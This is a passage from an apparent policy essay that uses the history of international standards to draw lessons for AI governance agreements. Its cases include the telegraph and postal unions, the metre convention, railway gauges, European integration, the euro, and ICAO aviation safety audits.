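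*Learning from Past Successes and Failures to Guide AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) takes 1865 as a model for AI because the delegates agreed on standards before incompatible systems became entrenched. Telegraphy was indeed still expanding, but governments had already spent 15 years making regional rules, and in Paris they mostly combined texts they had tried out. The delegates also rejected a French plan for a permanent commission with a member from every state. Three years later they accepted a smaller body, an administrative bureau in Bern.

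Édouard Drouyn de Lhuys, the French foreign minister, chaired the 1865 telegraph conference in Paris and called it "a veritable Peace Congress". At the signing five weeks later, he assured the delegates that the convention would not affect political relations between their governments, according to *International Telegraph Conference Paris, 1865* (1965). The second remark proved more accurate. The convention took effect on 1 January 1866, and by that summer at least eight of its founding states were fighting in the war between Prussia and Austria.

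### Post

Before 1874 a letter from Bavaria to the United States could take six routes, and the postage varied almost twentyfold, according to the Universal Postal Union (UPU 2024). Each country on the way calculated its share in its own currency and by its own weights. Fifteen countries met in Paris in 1863 to simplify this but agreed only on general principles. Heinrich von Stephan, a senior German postal official, then drew up a plan for a postal union, and the Swiss government called a conference in Bern in 1874. The union's 22 founders, counting Austria and Hungary separately, included Egypt and the United States.

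The *Treaty Concerning the Formation of a General Postal Union*, reproduced in full in "The World and Japan" Database, made the members "a single postal territory". The union rate for a letter of up to 15 grammes was 25 centimes, but a member could charge from 20 to 32 centimes to suit its currency. It could also add up to half the union rate for a sea journey of more than 300 nautical miles.

Most of the saving came from abolishing accounts. Each post office kept all the postage it collected and delivered incoming letters free, which is fair enough if most letters get a reply. The sending office still paid for transit. It gave each country its letters crossed 2 francs per kilogramme, which came to 3 centimes for a letter of full weight, and up to twice that for distances over 750 kilometres. Clerks weighed this mail for only two weeks, and the result set the payments until someone asked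 for a revision.

Transit was also where members had most reason to cheat, since a country on a busy route could hold up its neighbours' mail or overcharge for it. The treaty therefore guaranteed the right of transit and capped the price. If two members disagreed about what the treaty meant, each chose an uninvolved member as arbitrator. The transit rules did not cover mail to India or railway mail between New York and San Francisco, for which the administrations concerned kept their own arrangements.

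A member of the postal union could leave after three years if it gave a year's notice, but its letters would then be charged the union rate plus whatever separate treaties required. France signed in May 1875, seven months after the others. By then, staying out would have meant negotiating separately with a bloc that included all of France's neighbours.

By 1878 the union had 38 members with 652 million inhabitants, according to *The story of the Universal Postal Union* (Herren, 2024). Members had equal votes, but countries were not treated equally. European empires quickly brought in their colonies, while China joined only in 1914. Western countries and Japan ran their own post offices on Chinese territory, which earned them money and supported their political claims there.

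The telegraph and postal unions relied on state monopolies. A government that signed the postal treaty also ran the post office that had to carry it out. Private companies develop most advanced AI, so governments that agree on an AI standard still have to make those companies follow it.

### The metre and the meridian

Countries that used the metric system in the 1860s depended on copies of a metre bar in Paris, but scientists who wanted to connect land surveys across borders needed a more exact common reference. In 1875, 17 states agreed to pay for new prototypes and a permanent laboratory in Paris, the International Bureau of Weights and Measures. Under the terms in govinfo's *Convention—Weights and Measures*, members paid in proportion to population, and the bureau periodically compared their national standards with the prototypes, which only an international committee could access.

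The convention let members keep their own units for everyday trade. The United States signed it and kept the yard and the pound, though since 1893 it has defined both by the metre and the kilogram. The German states did make metric measures compulsory, but only under a common legislature. Agreeing on a reference standard is evidently much easier than changing the units people use every day.

A member could leave after 12 years with a year's notice, but it gave up its share in the prototypes and the bureau. A government that kept an inaccurate metre mainly hurt its own scientists and exporters, so it had good reason to welcome a check. Governments could set up a joint laboratory to test AI models in much the same way, but the comparison only partly holds, because a developer may not want anyone to find out what its model can do.

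A prime meridian, the line from which maps count longitude, should have been even easier to agree on. Delegates from 25 countries met in Washington in October 1884 to choose one. Sandford Fleming, a Canadian railway engineer in the British delegation, reported that ships with about 72 percent of the world's tonnage already used Greenwich, against about 8 percent for Paris. The French delegates asked for a neutral line that crossed neither Europe nor America. After their proposal failed, 22 countries voted for Greenwich, San Domingo voted against, and France and Brazil abstained.

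France had some practical reasons to resist Greenwich, since it would have had to change its charts while Britain changed nothing, but prestige was the larger cause of the delay. A conference of geodesists had suggested in 1883 that Britain might join the Metre Convention if the world accepted Greenwich. Britain joined in 1884, and France still abstained. France adopted Greenwich time only in 1911, 27 years later, though nobody had forced it to. Its law defined French time as Paris time minus 9 minutes and 21 seconds and did not mention Greenwich.

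### Railways in two federations

A country could be politically united and still lack common standards. The United States had been under one constitution since 1789, yet by the 1840s its railways had used seven different gauges, or widths of track. Most early builders expected only local traffic and let their engineers choose, but others wanted their lines to be incompatible. The New York & Erie picked a gauge of six feet to stop connecting rivals from drawing off its traffic, according to Invention & Technology's *One Gauge*. Congress fixed the gauge of the transcontinental line in 1863 but let the other railways choose their own.

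By the early 1880s most of the United States used the standard gauge of 4 feet 8.5 inches, but nearly 70 percent of southern track was 5 feet wide. Where the networks met, steam hoists lifted each car so that workers could change its wheels. One railway spent $33,355 on this work in 1885, equal to 21 percent of its net income.

*Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Gross, 2019) uses a simple model to show that no southern railway could easily fix the problem alone. Suppose one railway starts at the edge of the South and a second continues from it into the interior. The numbers in this table, which are invented but follow the model, give each railway's gain after the cost of conversion, with the border railway first.

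| | Interior railway converts | Interior railway does not |
|---|---|---|
| Border railway converts | 2, 1 | −1, 0 |
| Border railway does not | −1, −3 | 0, 0 |

If only the border railway converts, the break in gauge moves down the line, and the railway's savings do not cover its costs. If only the interior railway converts, long-distance freight meets two breaks instead of one. Both railways gain if they convert together, but neither wants to go first. Unlike France and Britain, which disagreed over the meridian, the railways agree on which gauge to choose because the rest of the country has already settled on one.

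The southern railways could act together because they belonged to a cartel, the Southern Railway & Steamship Association. Formed in 1875 to keep prices up, it gave each carrier a fixed share of the traffic. At first, carriers that exceeded their share had to hand over the extra revenue afterwards, and some refused. The cartel then required every member to deposit 20 percent of its revenue in advance. It also placed agents at stations and audited members' accounts. In effect, the carriers had created an authority that could collect fines, which separate states usually lack.

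In July 1885 the cartel's railways decided to convert. On 31 May and 1 June 1886, crews moved one rail three inches inwards along 13,000 miles of track. The new gauge of 4 feet 9 inches was close enough to standard gauge for the same trains to run on both. The share of southern track compatible with the rest of the country rose from 29 percent in 1885 to 92 percent in 1887.

Gross used the cartel's records to measure what changed after the conversion. They cover merchandise shipped on 52 routes from four northern ports to 13 southern cities between 1883 and 1890. He compared rail with steamship traffic on the same route before and after the conversion, because the break in gauge had never affected steamships. He also compared short routes with long ones. The break added the same cost at any distance, so removing it should have mattered most on short routes.

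Freight did move from ships to trains. On the shortest route, about 500 miles, the estimates imply that rail traffic rose by 50 percent and steamship traffic fell by 30 percent. The effect disappeared at roughly 700 to 750 miles. Steamships are not a clean comparison group, because some of the gap between the two reflects traffic that ships lost to trains. However, a separate analysis of market shares gave similar results.

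Total traffic grew no faster on short routes than on long ones, and prices did not fall. Gross found the cartel's rates for 36 routes. Between March 1886 and July 1887 the cartel changed only two of them, both by small increases. It charged the same rate by rail and by sea, and the steamship companies had no reason to accept a cut because they had saved nothing. Rate changes also needed unanimous agreement or a ruling by the cartel's arbitrators. In Gross's model, even a cartel that could change prices freely would pass on only a quarter of the saving. Shippers therefore got faster service at the old price, which gave them a reason to switch to rail but little reason to ship more.

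The finding on total traffic is less certain than the finding that traffic shifted to rail, because an equal increase on every route would be hard to distinguish from ordinary growth, and the records end after four years. Still, investors seem to have expected the railways to keep the gains. By the end of June, shares in the Louisville & Nashville, which ran across the edge of the South, had risen 17 percentage points more than would be expected from the market's movements.

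Gross argues that the cartel also made the conversion worth paying for, since competing railways would have had to pass their savings on to customers. He accepts that the South might eventually have converted without the cartel, and two major lines had already done so alone. A private cartel made the decision, 97 years after the constitution took effect.

Australia's colonies made a similar mistake despite having more warning. In the early 1850s New South Wales chose a gauge of 5 feet 3 inches, and Victoria followed. New South Wales then changed engineers and went back to 4 feet 8.5 inches, but Victoria had already ordered its trains and refused to change. Queensland built more cheaply at 3 feet 6 inches. When the colonies federated in 1901, they gave the new national government power to acquire or build railways within a state only if that state agreed.

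Passengers between Sydney and Melbourne had to change trains at the border until 1962, and a single gauge did not connect all the mainland state capitals until 1995. Federation gave Australia a common parliament, but the states kept control of their railways and would have had to pay for converting them. These two federations suggest that political union produces a common standard only if the common government has both the power and a reason to impose one.

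### The war of 1914

In August 1914 Germany and Austria-Hungary went to war with France, Russia and Britain. All five belonged to the telegraph, postal and metre unions. Britain cut Germany's undersea cables, and in 1917 its intelligence service intercepted a German diplomatic telegram on a route Britain controlled. The interception helped bring the United States into the war. Faveri and colleagues conclude that the war undermined the common telegraph framework because its members had assumed they would keep cooperating.

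This is true of the traffic but less so of the standards. Members had always been free to stop telegrams that threatened their security, and cutting a cable did not give anyone a reason to abandon Morse code. FCDO's *International Convention Modifying the Convention signed at Paris on May 20, 1875* (1923) records that Germany, Austria and Hungary joined France, Britain and Belgium in amending the Metre Convention in 1921. Delegates to ITU's *International Telegraph Conference (Paris, 1925)* were still revising regulations under an 1875 telegraph convention. The postal union also survived and became a United Nations agency in 1948.

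The unions are strong evidence that separate states can agree on common standards. They also support the claim that such standards last without political union, at least where a state that departs from them mainly hurts itself. They are much weaker evidence about rules that reward cheating, because the postal union's transit charges were among the few such rules and members could turn to arbitration.

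The history of the telegraph and postal unions counts against the claim, later developed by functionalist theorists, that common standards lead to political union. By 1914 the telegraph union had existed for 49 years and the postal union for almost 40, and neither had gained any say over its members' armies or even their domestic postage or telegraph rates.

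## European integration and its theories, 1943 to 2012

David Mitrany, a Romanian-born scholar who worked in Britain, wrote the founding text of functionalism, *A Working Peace System* (1943). The pamphlet proposed a separate international agency for each practical task, such as running railways, shipping or aviation, with only the powers and members that the task required. Mitrany opposed a European federation because he thought it would only create a larger state with larger conflicts. He expected the agencies to take over sovereignty gradually, giving the people who depended on them less and less reason to go to war.

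In *The Functional Approach to World Organization*, Mitrany (1948) wrote, "I do not represent a theory. I represent an anxiety." He had nevertheless made a prediction, and western European governments soon began to test something like it. *Que reste-t-il du fonctionnalisme international?*, a later critique, criticizes Mitrany for expecting debates among experts to settle political conflicts. The governments that founded the European Communities seem to have shared this doubt, because they set up a court and a council of ministers alongside the experts.

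### Theories of what comes first

Ernst Haas, in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), kept Mitrany's practical starting point but expected self-interested groups, rather than experts, to drive integration. Suppose six countries agree to trade steel freely. Producers find that foreign railways charge them more than they charge local producers, so they ask for common rules on freight, and later on taxes. Firms and unions that benefit form Europe-wide associations and take their demands to the new central authority, whose officials turn them into proposals. Haas called this process "spill-over", and his theory became known as neofunctionalism. He thought such an authority had the "power to redirect the loyalties and expectations of political actors".

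Niemann and Schmitter (2009) point out that neofunctionalists never settled on one definition of integration. But Haas and his fellow theorist Leon Lindberg agreed that it was a process in which regional institutions grow, rather than an end state. This makes the theory hard to refute, since a process that has stopped can always start again.

Economists described the same path but did not explain why states moved along it. Béla Balassa distinguished five forms of integration in *The Theory of Economic Integration* (1962). The table adds the dates when the European Economic Community (EEC), founded in 1958, or its successor, the EU, reached each one.

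| Form | What the members share | When Europe reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Free trade area | No duties on each other's goods | 1968 |
| Customs union | Also one tariff towards outsiders | 1968 |
| Common market | Also free movement of labour and capital | Labour in 1968, capital mostly in 1990 |
| Economic union | Also harmonised economic policies | Only in part |
| Total integration | A single economic policy under a common authority | Only for money, from 1999 |

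Balassa came to doubt that the stages in this list lead to political union. In *Types of Economic Integration*, Balassa (1976) quotes the Hungarian economist Imre Vajda, who thought economic union was a possible consequence of political union rather than a stage on the way to it. Balassa found that the EEC's experience supported Vajda.

In the 1990s, the American political scientist Andrew Moravcsik developed liberal intergovernmentalism, the main rival to Haas's theory. *Preferences, Power and Institutions in 21st-century Europe* (Moravcsik, 2018) restates it in three steps. Governments first work out what they want, mostly under pressure from domestic groups with a stake in the issue. They then bargain with each other, and finally create common institutions to hold each other to the agreement.

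Moravcsik uses the Nash bargaining model for the second step. In this model, each side gets what it would have without a deal plus half of what the deal adds. Suppose two states can produce 20 together, while alone the first would have 10 and the second 4. The deal adds 6, so the first state gets 13 and the second gets 7. If the second state then finds another partner that offers it 8, the deal adds only 2, and the shares become 11 and 9. The state that needs the agreement least does best, as Hanover did when it held out for extra customs revenue in the 1850s.

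Haas's theory implies that common rules in one field should create demands for common government in others, while on Moravcsik's account each step needs a new bargain and governments can stop at any point.

### Coal and steel

The European Coal and Steel Community (ECSC) was Haas's main case. By 1949 it was clear that the United States would soon let West Germany run its own heavy industry. Germany's neighbours feared that it would withhold coal and steel from them or build weapons again. In 1950 Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, proposed a plan by Jean Monnet, the head of French economic planning, to put coal and steel production under a common High Authority. Six countries signed the ECSC treaty in Paris in 1951.

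On paper, the High Authority had powers that the telegraph and postal unions lacked. Alter and Steinberg (2007), in *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community*, write that it could fine firms, withhold funds from them, forbid cartels and, in a "manifest crisis", set production quotas. Firms had to publish their prices and charge every customer the same. A court heard complaints from governments, companies and unions. The Dutch, who distrusted such an independent planning body, had insisted that a Council of Ministers approve the High Authority's main measures.

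Governments and firms ignored many of these rules from the start. The common market opened in February 1953 with a vote to abolish tariffs and quotas that no one was applying. France kept controlling its steel prices in breach of the treaty. Germany had promised to break up its steel companies but abandoned the effort by 1958, and Italy kept its special protection beyond the agreed five years.

In 1954 the High Authority admitted that most firms were not following its pricing rules and tried to legalise deviations of up to 2.5 percent from published prices. French and Italian steelmakers sued, and the court struck the concession down. Governments could also lose in court, but they were slow to comply. The judges ruled a German bonus for miners illegal in 1961, and Germany repealed it in 1964.

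The power to fine achieved so little because, by the mid-1950s, steel was no longer a Prisoners' Dilemma. The feared shortage had not come, American coking coal was cheap, and each government preferred to protect its own industry even if all the others did the same. Fines can hold together an agreement that its members still want, but these governments no longer wanted theirs. An AI treaty that states sign out of fear of a particular danger could fail in the same way if that fear fades.

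When coal prices collapsed in 1959, the High Authority asked governments to declare a manifest crisis. Germany, France and Italy refused. Governments did not agree to declare one for steel until 1981, after their own rescues had proved expensive and useless. Quotas then covered about 80 percent of steel products. Alter and Steinberg add that the treaty was due to expire in 2002, so governments could hand over emergency powers without fearing they would lose them for good. When steel slumped again in the early 1990s, governments refused to repeat the experiment.

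Haas's predictions about attitudes were somewhat more accurate. *German Businessmen and Union Leaders and the Schuman Plan* (1960) compares opinions in 1951 and 1957. Business leaders were more favourable to the Community at first, but union leaders became more favourable over time. The theory's predictions about policy were less accurate. Railways did charge foreign steel more than domestic steel, as in the textbook case of spill-over, but governments rejected the transport community that was supposed to follow.

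The failure of the European Defence Community was more dramatic. France had proposed a common army in 1950 so that West Germany could rearm inside it, and the six governments signed a treaty in 1952. Four parliaments approved it, but in August 1954 the French National Assembly voted it down by 319 to 264. Plans for a European political community failed along with it. The coal and steel market had been open for only 18 months, so this was an early test of spill-over. But the governments' next move also went against Haas's theory, because they gave the new EEC a Commission with weaker powers than the High Authority. The Commission could take a government to court, but the court could only declare a breach of the treaty.

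Two things did carry over from the Coal and Steel Community. One was a procedure by which a national court could ask the European court what the common rules meant. The other was governments' experience of being able to control the High Authority, which Alter and Steinberg suggest may have made them more willing to accept further integration.

### The customs union of 1968

The second attempt began with a general trade treaty, signed in Rome in 1957. Moravcsik's *A New Statecraft?* (1999) examines how much European officials influenced this and four later bargains. Monnet, whom many histories credit with the treaty, had opposed the common market. He wanted an atomic energy community instead, and secretly urged the German and French leaders to drop the market. German and Dutch politicians made the main proposals for the common market, and the governments negotiated the important compromises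 themselves.

The treaty gave the six countries until 1970 to remove tariffs on trade with each other. They finished in July 1968, 18 months early, despite a continuing dispute over who should make decisions. In 1965 the Commission's president, Walter Hallstein, tried to make an agreement on farm spending conditional on central financing, and Charles de Gaulle, the French president, withdrew his ministers for six months. The settlement of January 1966 in effect let any government veto a decision that affected its vital interests. Governments thus weakened the common institutions but kept building the customs union.

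Balassa's 1976 survey measured the EEC's effect on trade. Between 1959 and 1971, trade among its six members grew nearly sixfold, and its share of their total trade rose from a third to a half. Some of that increase could have been trade diversion, in which members buy from each other only because outsiders still pay the tariff. To check, Balassa compared the growth of imports with the growth of output before and after the EEC began.

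| Average growth per year, percent | 1953–59 | 1959–70 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Imports from all countries | 9.6 | 11.3 |
| Imports from outside the EEC | 8.3 | 8.9 |

Imports grew 1.8 times as fast as output before the EEC was formed and 2.1 times as fast afterwards. Imports from outside the EEC sped up slightly, whereas they should have slowed if the EEC had mainly diverted trade. Balassa acknowledges that other things also changed in those years, including tariffs, which were cut worldwide. Studies with different methods still found that new trade in manufactures was four to ten times as large as diverted trade. Food was the exception, because the common agricultural policy kept foreign produce out.

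The six had a well-functioning customs union while every government kept a veto, which supports the claim that common rules can work without political union. But they also had a court and a permanent staff, so their union was more institutional than the Zollverein, which Ploeckl calls the template for it.

Haas asked in *International Integration* (1961) whether other regions could imitate Europe. Most of those that tried did badly. Balassa found that only one group of developing countries, the Central American Common Market, had abolished its internal tariffs and set a common external tariff. Trade among its five members grew by more than 30 percent a year for most of the 1960s. In 1969 two of them, El Salvador and Honduras, fought a short war, and Honduras withdrew from the market. Most other groups bargained over tariffs item by item and stalled, partly because governments were anxious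 to protect their sovereignty.

### Product rules

Once the tariffs had gone, differences between national product rules, such as Germany's for beer and Italy's for pasta, became the main obstacle to trade. The EEC spent almost two decades trying to replace such rules with common ones.

The Treaty of Rome required unanimity for this, and officials wrote the technical details into the law itself. A directive, a law that each member must put into its own legislation, might set out how to build a tractor's rear-view mirror. One government could block it for the sake of one manufacturer, and by the time everyone agreed, the technology had often changed. The directive on architects' qualifications took about 17 years. Members also could not agree whether a product containing vegetable fat as well as cocoa butter was chocolate. A 1973 law left the question to each country, and the next one came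 in 2000.

The first way around this came from a court case about cassis, a blackcurrant liqueur from Dijon with between 15 and 20 percent alcohol. Rewe, a German retail group, wanted to import it, but German law required fruit liqueurs to have at least 25 percent. A German court used the procedure inherited from the coal and steel treaty to ask the European court whether Germany could enforce that minimum.

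Germany argued that weak liqueurs would get people used to alcohol and that strong ones would face unfair competition, since alcohol was the expensive ingredient. The judges replied in February 1979 that Germans already bought many weak drinks and often diluted the strong ones, and that a label showing the alcohol content would protect buyers just as well. A product lawfully made and sold in one member state should therefore be free to enter the others. An importing country could refuse it only for a good reason, such as public health, consumer protection, fair trading or effective tax collection, and only if its rule was no stricter than necessary.

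The *Cassis de Dijon* judgment required mutual recognition without any new treaty or vote. In 1980 the Commission told governments it would concentrate its harmonisation work on rules the judgment still allowed countries to enforce. This removed liqueurs and much else from the agenda but left machinery, toys and electrical goods, because each country could plausibly say its rules for them protected people's safety.

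In May 1985 the Council of Ministers adopted the "New Approach" for these products, which worked roughly as follows for toys.

1. A directive sets only essential requirements. A toy for children under three must not have parts small enough to choke on.
2. The Commission asks a European standards body to write the details. Its standard describes a small cylinder about the size of a young child's throat, and any loose part that fits inside the cylinder fails.
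3. The standard stays voluntary. A maker that follows it can assume that its toy meets the requirement, and other countries have to assume this too.
4. A maker that prefers another design can still sell it, but has to show an approved testing body that it is equally safe.
5. The maker puts the CE mark on the toy, which can then go on sale in every member country. A country that finds it dangerous can withdraw it but must tell the Commission why.

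Ministers now had to agree only on safety requirements, such as that toys must not choke children. They left technical details, such as the size of the cylinder used to test toys for small parts, to engineers. The European standards bodies also had more control over their members than the international bodies had over theirs. They adopted standards by weighted majority, and national bodies then had to withdraw any conflicting standards. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also sets requirements in law and leaves technical details to standards bodies.

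But ministers still had to agree unanimously on the essential requirements. The Single European Act, signed in 1986, amended the treaty to let them pass most single-market laws by qualified majority. Germany, France, Italy and Britain had ten votes each and smaller countries fewer, down to Luxembourg with two. A law needed 54 of the 76 votes, so two large countries could no longer block one without an ally bigger than Luxembourg.

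The Commission had listed about 300 laws that a single market would need by the end of 1992. Governments had adopted more than 90 percent of them by the deadline. The first New Approach directive, on simple pressure vessels, passed under the unanimity rule a few days before the Single European Act took effect in July 1987. Directives on toys, construction products and machinery followed within two years under the Act's new procedure.

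Rapid harmonisation therefore came after political change. The court had existed since the 1950s and had ruled in the 1960s that European law overrides national law. Without that authority, Germany could have ignored the judgment on cassis. Majority voting then allowed hundreds of laws to pass in a few years. This fits the finding by Correia de Brito and colleagues that mutual recognition of product rules exists only where states already have strong common institutions.

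The cause of the political change is less clear. *Negotiating the Single European Act* (Moravcsik 1991) argues that it came from a bargain between Britain, France and Germany, whose economic policies had moved closer after France gave up its attempt at socialist expansion in 1983. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, disliked European institutions but accepted majority voting to get the market she wanted. In his 1999 study, Moravcsik treats this case as a partial exception to his own theory, the only one among five cases. The package involved so many ministries that no national government could easily put it together, so the Commission did.

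The evidence also partly supports Haas. Ministers who faced 300 separate arguments preferred a voting rule, which is one plausible way for common standards to lead to common government. Moravcsik's choice of cases also makes officials and judges look weaker than they were, because he studied only negotiations over treaty changes, in which they had no formal power. His test excluded *Cassis de Dijon*, which was not a treaty change. *The Political Economy of European Integration*, a survey by an economist, concludes that each theory captures something important, which is probably right for product rules.

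### The barriers that remain

The single market opened in 1993, but differences between national rules remained. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated in October 2024 that the remaining barriers between EU countries were equivalent to tariffs of about 45 percent on goods and 110 percent on services. The Daily Economy's *Is the EU a Free Trade Zone?*, an opinion article, uses these figures to argue that the single market is largely a myth. It draws on Luis Garicano, an economist and former member of the European Parliament.

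Garicano gives several examples. A tin of AkzoNobel paint meets all the EU's chemical rules, but it must also carry one recycling logo for France, another for Spain and a material code for Italy. The tin is too small for all three, so the company keeps separate stocks. In 2022 the authorities in Austria, France and Italy ruled against websites that used Google Analytics, while other countries allowed it under the same EU data protection law. The Commission opened 173 cases against governments in the year to December 2024, a quarter of the number a decade earlier.

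The 45 percent figure needs more caution than these examples. Economists calculate such figures by looking at how much countries trade and finding the tariff that would explain why they don't trade more, not by adding up the cost of logos and paperwork. Suppose that people buy 4.4 times as much from suppliers in their own country as from similar suppliers across a border. If a 1 percent rise in costs reduces trade by about 4 percent, a tariff of 45 percent would explain the gap, because 1.45 to the power of 4 is about 4.4. If trade falls by 6 percent instead, a tariff of only 28 percent would explain the same gap.

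The method also counts everything else that makes people buy at home as a barrier, including language, habit and taste. If Germans prefer German bread, the estimate would stay higher even if every rule in Europe were identical. The estimate is better evidence for comparisons. The Daily Economy reports that trade between EU countries is less than half that between American states, but the states also share a language. Trade in goods within the EU grew from 11 to 24 percent of GDP between 1993 and 2023, though trade with the rest of the world also grew, from 8 to 15 percent. Trade in services grew at the same rate inside and outside the EU, so there is little sign that the single market did much to increase it.

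### Currency first or convergence first

Governments have argued about the order of integration most openly over money. The dispute began in 1969, when the leaders of the six countries agreed to plan a monetary union. Germany and the Netherlands, known as the "economists", thought that economies should first converge, with similar inflation and budgets, and that a common currency should come last, to crown the process. France, Belgium and the Commission, known as the "monetarists", thought that fixing exchange rates early would force governments to bring their policies into line. Their name is unrelated to Milton Friedman's theory of the money supply.

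A committee under Pierre Werner, Luxembourg's prime minister, tried to satisfy both in 1970. It proposed to advance monetary and economic integration together and reach full union in stages by 1980. The plan included a common system of central banks and a centre for economic policy that would answer to a European parliament. Governments began by narrowing the range in which their currencies could move against each other, and put off the political part. After the worldwide system of fixed exchange rates broke down in the early 1970s, Britain, Italy and France left the arrangement. In 1976, Balassa called monetary integration without coordinated economic policies a failure.

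A second committee, led by Commission president Jacques Delors and made up mainly of central bank governors, reported in 1989. It too proposed three stages, with binding limits on budget deficits because it did not trust financial markets to discipline governments in time. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 combined the two camps' demands. To satisfy the economists, it let a country join only if its inflation, interest rates and exchange rate were close to those of the most stable members, its deficit was no more than 3 percent of GDP, and its debt was below 60 percent or falling fast enough. It also set a final date of 1999, as the monetarists wanted. The treaty created a common central bank but no sizeable common budget.

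Countries that give up their own currencies can no longer set their own interest rates, so they should ideally boom and slump together. In 1998 the economists Jeffrey Frankel and Andrew Rose argued that critics were wrong to judge countries' suitability for a common currency by their past. Using thirty years of data from 20 industrial countries, they found that pairs that traded more also had more closely matched business cycles. If a common currency increased trade, countries might therefore become suitable partners after joining, even if they were unsuitable before. This is probably the best argument for acting first and converging later. Paul Krugman had predicted the opposite, because closer trade might lead regions to specialise, leaving each more vulnerable to a slump in its own industry.

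Frankel and Rose's data ended before the euro began, so they could only infer its effects from trade. A shared interest rate can work against convergence in a way that has little to do with trade. Suppose the central bank sets the rate at 3 percent, while prices rise by 1 percent a year in Germany and 3.5 percent in Spain. After inflation, the cost of borrowing is 2 percent in Germany and minus 0.5 percent in Spain. Spaniards therefore borrow and spend more, which pushes their prices up further. Even at these inflation rates, Spanish prices rise by 28 percent relative to German ones over ten years, and Spain can't offset this by devaluing because it no longer has its own currency.

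Eleven countries adopted the euro in 1999 and Greece followed in 2001. Lenders soon charged the Greek government almost as little as the German one, which looked like convergence. Money flowed south and financed a building boom in Spain and government deficits in Greece. Meanwhile, Moravcsik (2008) suggested that the EU might have settled into a stable form, which he called a "European Constitutional Settlement", and thought no great expansion of common powers was in sight.

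In late 2009 a new Greek government announced that the year's deficit would be more than 12 percent of GDP, over three times the previous official forecast. Lenders stopped treating euro members alike. By February 2012 the yield on ten-year Greek government bonds averaged about 29 percent, compared with about 2 percent for German bonds. Greece, Ireland and Portugal needed loans from other members and the IMF, and Spain needed help for its banks.

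The crisis also forced governments to build some of what the Werner committee had asked for. In 2012 they set up a permanent rescue fund, 25 of them signed a treaty on balanced budgets, and the euro countries agreed on common supervision of their largest banks. The panic eased that summer after Mario Draghi, president of the European Central Bank, promised to do whatever was needed to preserve the euro.

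Each camp could cite some of this as proof. The economists had warned that a common currency would not make economies converge, and for the first ten years they were right. The monetarists had expected the currency to lead to other institutions, and eventually it did, although Greece suffered a depression in the process. *European Integration at the Crossroads* (2011) is closer to the economists' view, and credits Balassa with predicting that a monetary union could not function properly without political unification. Even Moravcsik, who in 2018 still judged the EU effective and democratically legitimate, made an exception for the euro.

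The euro survived without a political union, however, and none of its members left. Leaving would have meant bank runs and default, so governments that disliked each other's terms still had to reach a deal. Few agreements are so hard to leave. A government that leaves an agreement on AI keeps its chips, laboratories and models, so a crisis is much less likely to lead it to build the institutions the agreement lacked.

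## Aviation, banking and money-laundering standards, 1944 to 2026

Governments enforce common rules on aviation, bank capital and money laundering, but these rules are easier to leave than the euro. An international body writes a standard, and each country's own regulator applies it. The international body cannot fine anyone, but if a regulator applies the standard badly, foreign governments, banks or investors penalize the country.

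| | Aviation | Banking | Money laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| International body | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Basel Committee on Banking Supervision | Financial Action Task Force (FATF) |
| Founding act | Treaty signed in Chicago, 1944 | Decision of central bank governors, 1974 | G7 communiqué, 1989 |
| Decision rule | Two-thirds of an elected council, unless most members object | Consensus | Consensus |
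| Monitoring | Audits of national regulators | Peer reviews of national rules | Mutual evaluations of laws and their results |
| Who imposes the cost | States that restrict or ban flights | Host countries and markets, often weakly | Banks and investors |

### Aircraft

Delegates from more than 50 countries met in Chicago in late 1944 to write rules for civil aviation after the war. The United States led the world in aircraft production and wanted as much freedom as possible for its airlines. Britain feared an American monopoly and wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. They never really settled the question, and governments still negotiate landing rights bilaterally. The technical subcommittees did agree on weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences. Regroup Playbook, a newsletter that suggests the International Civil Aviation Organization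 (ICAO) as a model for AI, quotes the American delegate Fiorello La Guardia's joke that "everybody is against bad weather".

The British plan would have given a common institution real power over an industry. Eighty years of shared technical standards have not revived it.

Under the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), ICAO's Council adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote. The standard then takes effect unless a majority of all member states object, currently 97 of 193. A state that finds a standard impracticable can depart from it but must immediately notify ICAO, which tells the other members. Governments therefore have less reason to block a standard they dislike.

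However, departing from a standard can make it harder for a country's aircraft and crews to operate abroad. Members have to accept each other's certificates for aircraft and crews only if the home country's requirements are at least as strict as the international minimum. An aircraft that falls short must carry a list of its defects and needs permission to enter another country. The system combines mutual recognition with a harmonised minimum, which may explain why it works without a common court like the one that enforces mutual recognition inside the EU.

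Fearon counted air traffic guidelines among the few largely self-enforcing agreements, and a pilot who ignores them is among the first in danger. Safety inspection is closer to an enforcement problem, because a government saves money by hiring too few inspectors and many of the passengers it puts at risk are foreigners.

The United States began checking foreign regulators in the early 1990s. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reports in its notice *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2024) that the first assessments found two-thirds of these regulators were failing to meet their obligations under the Chicago treaty. ICAO started its own audits in 1999. Its auditors work through a standard list of questions, 790 in the 2020 edition, and a state's score is the percentage of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily. ICAO declares a "significant safety concern"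 when it finds a state's oversight too weak to ensure that ICAO's standards are applied, even if no particular airline is known to be unsafe.

Other governments decide what to do about a bad result. When the FAA downgraded Mexico, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add any, and American airlines could no longer sell tickets under their own names on flights operated by Mexican airlines (FAA, *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico's Safety Assessment*). The EU is harsher, and since 2006 it has published a list of airlines that may not enter its airspace. In June 2026 the list banned 154 airlines, 126 of them because regulators in 16 countries supervised them inadequately (European Commission, *Commission updates EU Air Safety List*, 2026). The list can also include airlines that don't fly to the EU (Delpero, *Which airlines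 are banned in the European Union and why*, 2026).

Thailand faced these penalties in 2015. ICAO's inspectors found 33 significant safety concerns there in January and informed governments in March. Within a week, Japan had blocked new flights from Thailand, and South Korea was considering similar measures, as The Jakarta Post's *Thai airlines face scrutiny over safety bans new flights* (2015) reported. In June, ICAO put a red flag beside Thailand's name on its website.

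*How Thailand lifts the red flag status* (2017), a timeline from the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand, shows how the government responded. In October 2015 the government replaced its aviation department with an authority that had regulatory power. The authority brought in experts from a subsidiary of the British regulator and made airlines that flew abroad apply for new operating certificates. By September 2017 nine airlines had one, and the rest had to suspend their international flights. ICAO removed the red flag that October.

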